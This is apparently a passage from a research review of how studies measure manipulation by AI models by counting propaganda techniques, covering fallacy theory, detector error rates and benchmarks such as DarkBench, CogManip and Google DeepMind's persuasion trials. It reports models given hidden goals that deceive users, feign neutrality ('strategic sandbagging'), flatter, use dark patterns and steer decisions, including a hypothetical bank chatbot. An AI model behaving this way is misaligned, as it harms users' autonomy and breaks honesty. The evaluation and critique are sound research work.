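Several techniques on the modern lists are fallacies from logic textbooks, such as the appeal to authority, the straw man and the black-and-white fallacy. A fallacy is usually defined as a type of argument that seems convincing but does not support its conclusion. But arguments of these types are not always bad, so an annotator who finds one has not necessarily found bad reasoning, let alone manipulation.

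Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, argue that arguments labelled as fallacies are often good. They present a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, for example as "an expert said it, so it must be true", the argument is plainly invalid, but hardly anyone outside a textbook makes it. If we define it loosely, as "an expert said it, so it is probably true", people make the argument all the time, but they are often right to do so, and the definition no longer separates good arguments from bad ones.

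Attacks on someone's character are not always manipulative either. In court, a lawyer may reasonably point out that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, and readers have good reason to be suspicious of medical research by people on a drug company's payroll. These ties don't prove that the witness or the researchers are wrong, but they justify a closer look. An annotator using the 2019 list could mark both challenges as "doubt", the technique of questioning someone's credibility. Some appeals to fear are similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, graphic depictions of the dangers of smoking or of texting while driving are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them.

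Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, treated an appeal to an expert as a reasonable but provisional argument. To tell good cases from bad, he matched such arguments with critical questions that a listener can ask. If the speaker can't answer them, the argument loses its force. Boudry and colleagues mention that it matters what field the expert works in, what their track record is and how many other experts agree.

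In the flood warning, how seriously the residents should take the chief engineer's word depends on whether she is an expert on embankments, whether her earlier predictions came true, and whether other engineers agree with her. If she specialises in sewage and predicts disaster every winter, for example, they should look for better evidence. An annotator can't get this information from the marked sentence alone.

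Her track record alone can make an enormous difference. Suppose residents think there is a 20 per cent chance that the wall will fail, and that the engineer raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where a wall is about to fail and in 5 per cent of cases where it is sound. After her alarm, the chance that the wall will fail is:

> (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

If she also raises the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the wall is sound, the result is only 0.22, and residents learn almost nothing from her. The argument has the same form in both cases, and an annotator would mark the same eight words. Boudry and colleagues cite research by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who analyse fallacies with probability calculations like this one. Hahn and Oaksford's experiments suggest that people can reliably tell sound versions of these arguments from fallacious ones.

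Boudry and colleagues also say that clear-cut fallacies are rare in real debate. They looked at pseudoscience, where they expected fallacies to be most common, and found that most supposed fallacies were reasonable types of argument that needed more information to assess. They support this with worked examples rather than a count of arguments, so it is hard to know how rare clear-cut fallacies are.

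Boudry (2026), in *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, goes further and calls himself a "fallacy apostate". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his account of looking for clear-cut fallacies in real life and finding hardly any. He thinks students who have to find fallacies for an assignment will lower their standards. Annotators whose job is to find techniques may be tempted to do the same.

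The 2019 corpus fits this view in one respect, since its annotators found only 15 straw man arguments. But they may well have missed others, so this is weak evidence that writers rarely use straw men.

Some people who accept the dilemma still want to keep the list. The NESS (2017), a sceptics' blog, accepts that the Fallacy Fork exists but disagrees about what it implies for practical critical thinking. Boudry and colleagues think the theory can help people ask for the missing parts of an argument. If someone attacks an opponent's character, for instance, a listener can ask what it has to do with the claim. They object to the label "fallacy" because people use it to dismiss arguments without hearing them out. For example, when someone cites the consensus of climate experts, climate deniers dismiss it as "ad populum", an illegitimate appeal to popular opinion. They could use a program's count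 of appeals to authority in the same way.

### Manipulation without a technique to mark

Omission, which the 1937 list covered under card stacking, is hard to label by marking spans of text because it leaves no words to mark. The usual formulas for scoring a detector also divide by the length of the marked span, which would be zero for an omission. Labelling the text as a whole would solve both problems.

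Deciding which omissions count is harder. The manager's notice leaves out the forecast, but it also leaves out the temperature of the river, the mayor's name and almost every other fact about the town. The forecast matters because it would change what the workers decide. An annotator can only recognize this by knowing that the forecast exists, what decision the workers face and whether they have already heard the forecast. A team that wants its annotators to agree closely therefore has good reason to drop the label.

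People can also mislead through their choice of words, without leaving anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than that 10 per cent die. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient. Neither sentence would add to a count of propaganda techniques.

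A plain lie can also contain none of the listed techniques. The leaflet's claim that a buyer had offered 40 million crowns would be an example if no buyer had made that offer. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants their partner to clean the house and falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a perfectly rational decision based on a false belief.

Flattery is largely missing from the lists too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, starting with charm. The ten also include peer pressure and playing on fear, guilt and self-doubt. These four have counterparts among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for, but charm does not. Charm would be difficult to define as a cue because a sincere compliment and a calculated one can use the same words, and some people would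 call even the calculated one harmless.

A speaker's concealed aim may not appear in the text. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, but did not tell it to use manipulative cues and instructed it not to deceive. Fewer than one reply in ten contained a cue, although the model had the covert goal throughout. The model may have pursued that goal with fair arguments in the other replies, so they were not necessarily manipulative. But a participant who knew about the goal might well have treated those arguments differently, and counting cues does not show whether participants knew.

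A chatbot can also steer people over the course of a conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that it can adjust its approach to each answer and persuade in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot to sell the bank's own investment fund. The chatbot asks a customer about retirement, mentions what inflation does to savings, and later compares the fund with two worse ones. After twenty friendly, accurate replies, the customer moves all their savings into the fund. Researchers who checked each reply separately might find no cues. To notice the steering, they would have to compare the customer's original intentions with the final decision, and know which products the chatbot had never mentioned.

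### The case for counting techniques

Supporters of technique counts can reply that a count can be evidence of manipulation without being proof. Suppose that 10 per cent of the texts in a collection are manipulative, and that 80 per cent of the manipulative texts have a high count, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A text with a high count then has a 23 per cent chance of being manipulative, compared with 3 per cent for a text with a low count. With those figures, the count would be very useful for deciding which texts to read first, even though most of the texts with a high count would not be manipulative.

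A count of techniques that helps identify manipulation in one collection of texts may be useless in another. Honest emergency warnings probably use fear and urgency about as often as dishonest ones, so a high count probably would not help an assessor tell them apart. A count is more informative when researchers compare texts of the same kind, written for the same purpose, and have checked how often techniques accompany manipulation in such texts.

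Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a strict definition, which also helps the case for lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that no set of conditions fits every case of manipulation and nothing else. Cohen holds that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and then ask whether that feature is a problem. If they are right, falling short of a definition is no objection to a list of techniques. But the features Cohen considers typical include exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target, and a reader can't establish most of these from the text alone.

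Researchers can also make the labels more sensitive to context. Akbulut and colleagues include false promises and a false sense of urgency among their cues, so a judge who applies these properly has to ask whether the promise or the urgency is real. An annotator with the flood forecast could see that the warning's urgency was not false and, with a suitable label, mark the manager's omission. Lee and Lee similarly separated fair testimonials from unfair ones in 1939.

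Context is easier to supply in a test of an AI model than for a newspaper article. Akbulut and colleagues wrote the model's instructions, so they knew its goal. They also invented the investment funds and food supplements it discussed in some experiments, so they could have checked its claims about them and looked for important omissions. But they measured the rate of cues only in the conversations about public policy, where it is much harder to settle what is true and what a fair account would include. Context-sensitive labels also require annotators to judge whether an appeal is fair, so they may agree less often.

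A different defence is that every case of manipulation involves process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues think. Many philosophers agree at least that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. On this view, developers should record a model's attempts at manipulation even if every attempt fails.

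Other philosophers think this view condemns too much. Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that it does.

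Someone who believes that manipulation is always wrong to some degree could defend the flood warning's high score by arguing that the warning was manipulative but justified, like the tactics of an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. That could be true if the official would have sent any message that worked. It is much less plausible if the official wanted residents to understand the danger and chose urgent words because there was little time. Residents who left Mill Street because they feared drowning had an excellent reason to leave, and the official had helped them see it.

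## What do technique counts say about AI models so far?

Researchers who count techniques in the output of AI models seldom have the context needed to tell a flood warning from a threat. The conclusions they can draw about a model depend on the instructions they gave it and on how often their detector or LLM judge is wrong.

### Propaganda on request

Julia Jose, Ritik Roongta and Rachel Greenstadt of New York University describe an experiment of this kind in *When Agents Persuade*. They had a small OpenAI model reduce each of 1,000 news articles to a thesis, for example that Bahrain is ready to welcome more Filipino workers. They then had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write articles from the theses, using one prompt for propaganda and another for neutral news. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda prompt, so the experiment has no counts for them.

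The researchers trained two kinds of detector on articles written by people. The first classifies a whole article as propaganda or not, and had an F1 of 0.98 on test articles. The second is a set of six detectors, each of which identifies sentences containing one technique: loaded language, name calling, exaggeration or minimisation, doubt, appeal to fear, or flag-waving. Their average F1 was 0.82. An earlier version built to mark the exact phrase reached only 0.30.

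The article classifier labelled 99 per cent of GPT-4o's propaganda articles as propaganda, along with 99 per cent of Mistral's and 77 per cent of Llama's. For the neutral prompt, the figures were 0 per cent for GPT-4o, 24.5 per cent for Mistral and 14.4 per cent for Llama. Llama's neutral articles averaged 2.6 techniques, while its propaganda articles in a later run averaged 24.1.

The researchers asked for much of this difference in their prompts. For the propaganda articles, they told the model to take an extreme position, leave out opposing views and adopt "a passionate and urgent tone throughout the article". For the neutral articles, they told it to remove any "emotionally charged, loaded, or propagandistic language". A model that follows these instructions will use more loaded language in the propaganda articles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these three models could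 write in the style of propaganda and would do so when told to, but poor evidence of how often they use the techniques when a user asks for something else. The researchers would have learned more about the models' default behavior from a third prompt that requested only a persuasive article.

The same problem affects the comparison with human writers. All three models used loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving more often than the human authors of propaganda articles did. GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often and appeals to fear four times as often, and Mistral used appeals to fear twice as often. But the human authors had not been told to sound passionate and urgent about every topic, as the models had. The researchers also counted techniques per article rather than per word, so the models would have higher counts if they wrote longer articles.

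The exception is name calling, which GPT-4o used about as often as people did, Mistral about half as often and Llama about a third as often. Longer articles can't explain a lower count, and the prompt did little to encourage restraint. Training against insults may have had some effect, but the experiment doesn't test this. Adding the counts for all techniques together hides this difference, because the increase in loaded language is larger than the decrease in name calling.

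### Checking the detectors

Three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detectors' output. They agreed well on which articles were propaganda, with an alpha of 0.83. For the techniques, the researchers compared how many times each person or detector found a technique in an article. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

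| Technique | Agreement between two people | Agreement between the detector and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The detector for doubt mostly flagged questions, and the researchers dropped it from their results. The loaded-language detector matched people's judgments about as well as people matched each other's.

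These figures are higher than most of the agreement figures for news articles and tweets, partly because the task was easier, since two people can report the same number of appeals to fear without marking the same sentences. The sample also mixed neutral articles, which contain few techniques, with propaganda articles full of them, and almost any method could tell those apart. The researchers also treated all counts of four or more as equal, so the check can't show whether the detector is right when it finds twelve instances of loaded language in one article and six in another. The comparison between models relies on differences of that kind. No one checked the technique labels on GPT-4o's articles, which had the highest counts.

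The detectors flagged some ordinary writing as propaganda. The flag-waving detector reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message from someone praying for their state after an earthquake. The name-calling detector flagged a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", although the reporter was only quoting them. A sentence about sugar prices "languishing" at a low level counted as loaded language. The detector for appeals to fear had trouble distinguishing alarmism from ordinary reporting, such as an article about people wondering when the next big earthquake would come. A model that writes a lot of local news or quotes angry people would therefore get a higher count, even if it used no propaganda techniques itself.

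Using a large language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.89 at detecting loaded language, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. Results can be much worse for manipulation in conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues wanted to warn people when a chatbot used one of 17 manipulative tactics on them. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. An LLM classifier barely agreed with them, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.11.

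Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and had the chatbot state, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use. This worked well enough for their experiment because they had written the chatbot's instructions. A regulator or user who sees only the replies can't use this method.

### How errors distort a rate

Two properties of a detector determine how far the rate it reports differs from the true one. Sensitivity is the share of replies with a technique that the detector flags, and is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of replies without a technique that it correctly leaves alone. The detector's reported rate is then:

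> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part of the sum is the correct findings, and the second part is the false alarms. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model uses a technique in 5 per cent of its replies. The detector will report:

> 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0875, or 8.75 per cent

More than half of the flagged replies are false alarms, because replies without the technique are much more common. If a new version of the model uses the technique in 10 per cent of its replies, the detector reports 12.5 per cent. The true rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only 43 per cent.

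If researchers know both properties, they can work backwards:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Estimates of how often Llama writes propaganda when given a neutral prompt depend on whose labels are treated as correct. Two of the annotators in *When Agents Persuade* read the same batch of 100 articles. One considered 65 of them neutral, and the article classifier had flagged 6 of those as propaganda. The other considered 58 neutral, and the classifier had flagged none of those. The classifier flagged 14.4 per cent of the articles Llama wrote from neutral prompts. The true rate would be about 6 per cent by the first annotator's labels and about 15 per cent by the second's. These estimates rest on small numbers and assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on all of Llama's articles. Still, they differ by a factor of more than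 two, even though the two annotators agreed very well (their kappa was 0.85).

As with the Russian and Polish newspapers, uneven errors can make two equal rates look different. Suppose two models each use a technique in 10 per cent of their replies. One writes plainly, and the detector's specificity on its replies is 0.95. The other has a livelier style that causes more false alarms, so the specificity is 0.90. The detector will flag 12.5 per cent of the first model's replies and 17 per cent of the second's, and testing more replies will not remove this difference.

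### Dark patterns in chatbots

Some researchers have replaced the propaganda lists with lists made for chatbots. Dark patterns were originally tricks in the design of websites and apps, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, adapted the idea to conversation and looked for six patterns:

- *User retention*: the chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship with the user.
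- *Sneaking*: it changes the meaning of a text that it was supposed to rephrase or summarise.
- *Harmful generation*: it produces dangerous content, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets.
- *Anthropomorphism*: it presents itself as a person.
- *Brand bias*: it favours its maker's products.
- *Sycophancy*: it is untruthful in order to reinforce the user's beliefs.

The list overlaps very little with the propaganda lists, and some of its items are not manipulation of the user. For example, a chatbot that writes the essay on starvation diets is doing what the user asked, even if the result is bad.

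Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke the patterns, with help from language models, and gave them to 14 models. In one prompt, a lonely user asks the chatbot to talk to them every day. They then used three LLMs as judges to check the replies for the patterns. The reported average of 48 per cent comes from only one judge, GPT-4o. The other two detected the patterns less often in the same replies.

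| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Harmful generation | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Average | 32% | 43% | 48% |

Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. The judges' agreement with them was nearly perfect for harmful generation (kappas from 0.90 to 0.98), which is also the pattern where the three judges' totals are closest. Agreement was lower for sneaking (0.42 to 0.56), where it is often hard to say whether a model has corrected the grammar of a strongly worded opinion or toned the opinion down. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.73 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.27 with Gemini.

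The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average whichever model was the judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or tied for it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 16 per cent with one judge and 30 per cent with another, so whether a company kept a promise to stay below 20 per cent could depend on which judge it used.

Results also depend on the rest of the test. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to ten patterns and tested nearly 40 models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Three LLM judges decided each label by majority vote. The average rate was 28 per cent in Chinese and 29 per cent in English. Both are well below the earlier 48 per cent, but the difference may come from changes in the test rather than improvements in the models.

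Yet GPT-4o's rate of dark patterns fell from 55 per cent in the first benchmark to between 20 and 23 per cent in the second. The second benchmark added new patterns, but they can't fully explain the drop, because the model's rate for user retention alone fell from 84 per cent to between 36 and 40 per cent. The prompts, judges and counting rules also changed, and any of them could be responsible. Comparing the two averages therefore doesn't show whether newer models use fewer dark patterns.

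### Conversations with a hidden goal

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in four-turn conversations based on 1,000 scenarios about matters such as shopping, career choices and emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and fabrication. The total therefore reflects how intensely a model used the strategies as well as how many it used.

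The tested model had to write down its plan before each reply, and the judge read both. This gives the judge some evidence of intent, but the researchers had asked for a manipulative plan, or something close to one. In the prompt, they gave the model a hidden target and a list of the user's "vulnerabilities", told it to work out how to reach the target, and forbade it to mention the target to the user.

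A model that obeyed these instructions could hardly avoid two of the three highest-scoring strategies, "tactical deception" (appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing others) and "strategic sandbagging" (pretending to be neutral while having a definite aim). The other, flattery and excessive empathy, may be better evidence about the models themselves.

The judge's instructions pushed the scores up further. The judge was told that even "one extra empathetic sentence" could be manipulation, and that it should find as many strategies as possible and not give a zero lightly. Such a judge will miss little manipulation, but it is also likely to flag a lot of text that isn't manipulative.

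One of the researchers' own experiments supports this. They told DeepSeek V3.2 to give objective, complete information and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for making the user dependent each fell by more than a point, but its scores for strategic sandbagging, tactical deception and obfuscation rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may just have worded its replies more cautiously. If so, the judge treated an attempt to be neutral as a sign of manipulation, and the total combines scores that should move in opposite directions.

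Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations to check the judge's scores. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's, which is fairly weak evidence that the judge is reliable, though Yue and colleagues call it strong. Differences in the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores. The researchers also rescaled each annotator's scores before comparing them, because some people used the range from 0 to 120 while the judge mostly gave totals between 20 and 40. Because of this rescaling, the check doesn't support any particular total.

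Four models had average totals above 30 in the tests by Yue and colleagues: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. The gap between them and the other nine models is too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 was in the lower group, although it is one of the most capable models tested. This is evidence that the models respond differently to a hidden target, at least as GPT-4o judges it. It doesn't show that the four models would manipulate a user when they have no hidden target.

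### Length and denominators

Longer replies are more likely to contain a manipulative technique. If each sentence a model writes has a 3 per cent chance of containing a manipulative cue, 14 per cent of its five-sentence replies will contain at least one, compared with 46 per cent of its twenty-sentence replies. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity as the share of replies with at least one cue, so a model that writes twenty-sentence replies would score about three times as high as one that writes five-sentence replies, even if both used cues at the same rate per sentence.

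False alarms build up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of sentences that contain no technique, it will find at least one technique in 64 per cent of technique-free articles with twenty sentences and in 87 per cent of those with forty.

Reply length varies a lot between models. In the conversations of Yue and colleagues, GPT-5.4's average reply was more than four times as long as Llama 4 Maverick's. GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies but wasn't in the high-scoring group, so length doesn't determine the total. An analyst would still have to adjust for length before comparing the other models closely.

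Dividing by the number of words solves this problem, but padded replies can then lower a model's rate. Refusals also affect the result. Liu and colleagues left out every prompt that a model refused to answer for safety reasons. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 prompts. The cautious model refuses 40 of them and answers the others in 100 words each. The talkative model answers all of them in 300 words each.

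| | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one technique | 18 | 25 |
| Techniques in total | 24 | 60 |
| Share of all prompts that lead to a technique | 18% | 25% |
| Share of answered prompts that lead to a technique | 30% | 25% |
| Techniques per answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Techniques per 1,000 words | 4 | 2 |

The talkative model looks worse by two of the four rates and better by the other two. The right rate depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many techniques users will meet should divide by all prompts, including those the model refused, since a refusal exposes users to no techniques. Someone studying a model's style should divide by words. Readers can calculate any of these rates if a report gives the number of prompts, refusals, words, techniques, and replies with at least one technique.

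### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Mistral Small 3 from January 2025, and several of the 14 models in the first dark-pattern benchmark are older still. Liu and colleagues included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of any model in their main test, at about 18 per cent in Chinese. Its published English average is 12 per cent, but its English rates for the separate patterns average about 17 per cent, which would still be the lowest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more recent, but their makers have replaced them too.

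Whether older results still apply seems to depend on the behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates. Every model gave users more reasons for the user's own view than against it, and the level of sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. For this one cue, a result from an older model may still be a reasonable guide to newer ones.

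Willingness to persuade people of extreme views has changed much more. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model attempts to persuade on subjects such as radicalisation, not which techniques it uses. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never made the attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A count of techniques in GPT-4o's propaganda is therefore weak evidence of how a newer OpenAI model would respond to the same prompt, and no evidence of how Google's models would.

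Even an up-to-date rate may not describe a model in general. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios and scored them with fixed rules instead of a list of techniques. In a sales task, for instance, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and a program compared the model's answers with the product's true specifications and known defects. In a bargaining task, the program checked whether the model had overstated how much it valued the goods.

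The researchers ranked the models in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in the sales task. With only six models, a comparison between any two tasks is imprecise, but an average this close to zero across all ten pairs of tasks is hard to reconcile with a stable tendency to manipulate.

The causes also differed between tasks. In the sales task, models misled the buyer mainly when the product was bad, and their instructions made much less difference. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the instructions mattered most. Zaman and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to vary the task, the instructions and the incentives together. A developer who tests a model only with good products could accurately report a low rate of manipulation, but that rate might not hold when a customer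 uses the model to sell a defective one.

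## Do replies with more techniques influence people more?

A count of techniques predicts a model's influence only if the techniques work on people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why reading the replies can't show whether they do. An automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's output, but their effect depends on who the user is, what they already thought and the context. The researcher's team therefore relies on randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people to talk to different versions of a model.

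Such a trial measures persuasion, whether fair or manipulative. To find out whether manipulation works, researchers also have to record how the model tried to persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues recorded both the model's methods and their effect on people in the same conversations.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on three subjects: public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their view again. Chance put about a third of them in each of three groups:

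- *Explicit steering*: they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- *Non-explicit steering*: they talked to the same model with the same kind of secret goal, but without the instruction to use cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- *Flip cards*: they talked to no one and turned over cards that favoured one side.

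In the policy experiments, people discussed a national question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, typically one strong and one gentle. Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges.

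The researchers measured changes of belief in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who disagreed with the side the model or the cards favoured had to cross the midpoint of the scale to count as changed. Someone who was neutral or already agreed had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These measures are crude, since a move from 5 to 45 doesn't count as a change but a move from 49 to 51 does.

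The researchers also gave people chances to act. Policy participants could sign a petition that matched their final view and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The others could ask to speak to an adviser, and could invest their bonus or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the petitions, funds, groups and supplements, and told everyone so afterwards.

Finally, an LLM judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (blaming or running down another group), making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt their environment, such as the news media or the people around them. The researchers had tested the judge only on policy conversations, so they did not count cues in the other two subjects.

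### More cues, similar results

On public policy, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt. The two conditions differed far less in their outcomes than in how often cues appeared.

| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
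|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their belief | 371 of 660 (56%) | 377 of 684 (55%) | 312 of 666 (47%) |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. Under explicit steering, 371 people strengthened their belief and 289 did not, so the odds were 371 ÷ 289, or 1.28. With the flip cards, the odds were 312 ÷ 354, or 0.88. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.46, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio for non-explicit steering was 1.39.

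Both versions of the model did significantly better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, changing them and getting signatures. The two versions didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. One version used manipulative cues at more than three times the rate of the other, and the share of people who strengthened their belief was one percentage point higher. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful.

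They also looked at whether people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and raising doubts about a person's environment were associated with more. None of the cues had a significant association with signing or donating. If these associations reflect real effects, a total that weights every cue equally combines some cues that help persuade people with others that make persuasion less likely.

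In Google DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that the results suggest certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but that this needs more research. The evidence for such a link is weak, because changing one's mind about high-speed rail is not in itself a harm, and no cue was linked to anything people did.

The rate of cues also depended on whether the model was talking to a person or to another language model. When language models played the participants, the judge found cues in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. A developer who tested only with simulated users could report a rate more than twice as high as the one real people encountered.

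### Finance and health

The policy results are the best known, but explicit steering made more of a difference in the other two subjects.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened their belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
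| Health: strengthened their belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |

The explicitly steered model was significantly better than the other version at strengthening beliefs about investments, and at both strengthening and changing beliefs about supplements. These were three of the six belief comparisons across the three subjects. It was ahead on all twelve outcomes, though often by less than a percentage point, and its lead on behaviour was never significant. The study is therefore not proof that telling a model to manipulate makes no difference.

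Nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so we can't tell whether they made the difference. In health, participants' ratings suggest a different explanation. On a five-point scale, they rated the explicitly steered model 3.32 for being knowledgeable and 3.16 for helpfulness, compared with 2.78 and 2.71 for the other version. In the policy conversations, the two versions had nearly identical scores on both. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make for a dull conversation. The explicit instructions may have made it less rigid, and people might then have listened more to the livelier chatbot, whatever cues it used.

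The flip cards were unusually effective in health too, perhaps because they were presented as reviews by a focus group. They beat the non-explicitly steered model by 8 percentage points on strengthening beliefs. The model seems weak in health partly because the researchers compared it with these cards.

Results also differed by country. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American ones in policy and health, but they were more willing to sign, donate or pay. Testing only in Britain would have given a developer a poor idea of the model's influence in India, and measuring only beliefs would have put the countries in the wrong order for behaviour.

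### How good was the judge?

The comparison between cues and outcomes is only as reliable as the labels. For 499 replies, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers, plus others from experts and their own team. They tested the judge against these annotations in stages, with very different results.

For the clear cases, two to five outside experts, all university professors who study influence, labelled plain examples with and without each cue. The judge's accuracy (the share of its labels that were right) was 0.948, its precision was 0.928, and its recall was 0.938.

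For the hard cases, the researchers took up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This set had many borderline examples and no obvious negatives. Measured against two human annotators, the judge's accuracy fell to 0.573 and its precision to 0.699. Because the set included only flagged replies, the test can't show how many cues the judge misses in ordinary conversation.

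Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople, which is slightly less agreement than chance would produce. The researchers take the higher figure as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, version of the concept. That is a generous reading of such a low alpha. A fairer one is that there was no shared standard for borderline replies against which to measure the judge.

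Still, these errors probably don't explain the gap between the two kinds of steering. If only 70 per cent of the flagged replies really contained a cue, the rates would fall to about 21 and 6 per cent, not counting any cues the judge missed, and the first would still be more than three times the second. The errors matter more for the findings on individual cues, which depend on the judge picking the right conversations.

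### Could the cues still have worked?

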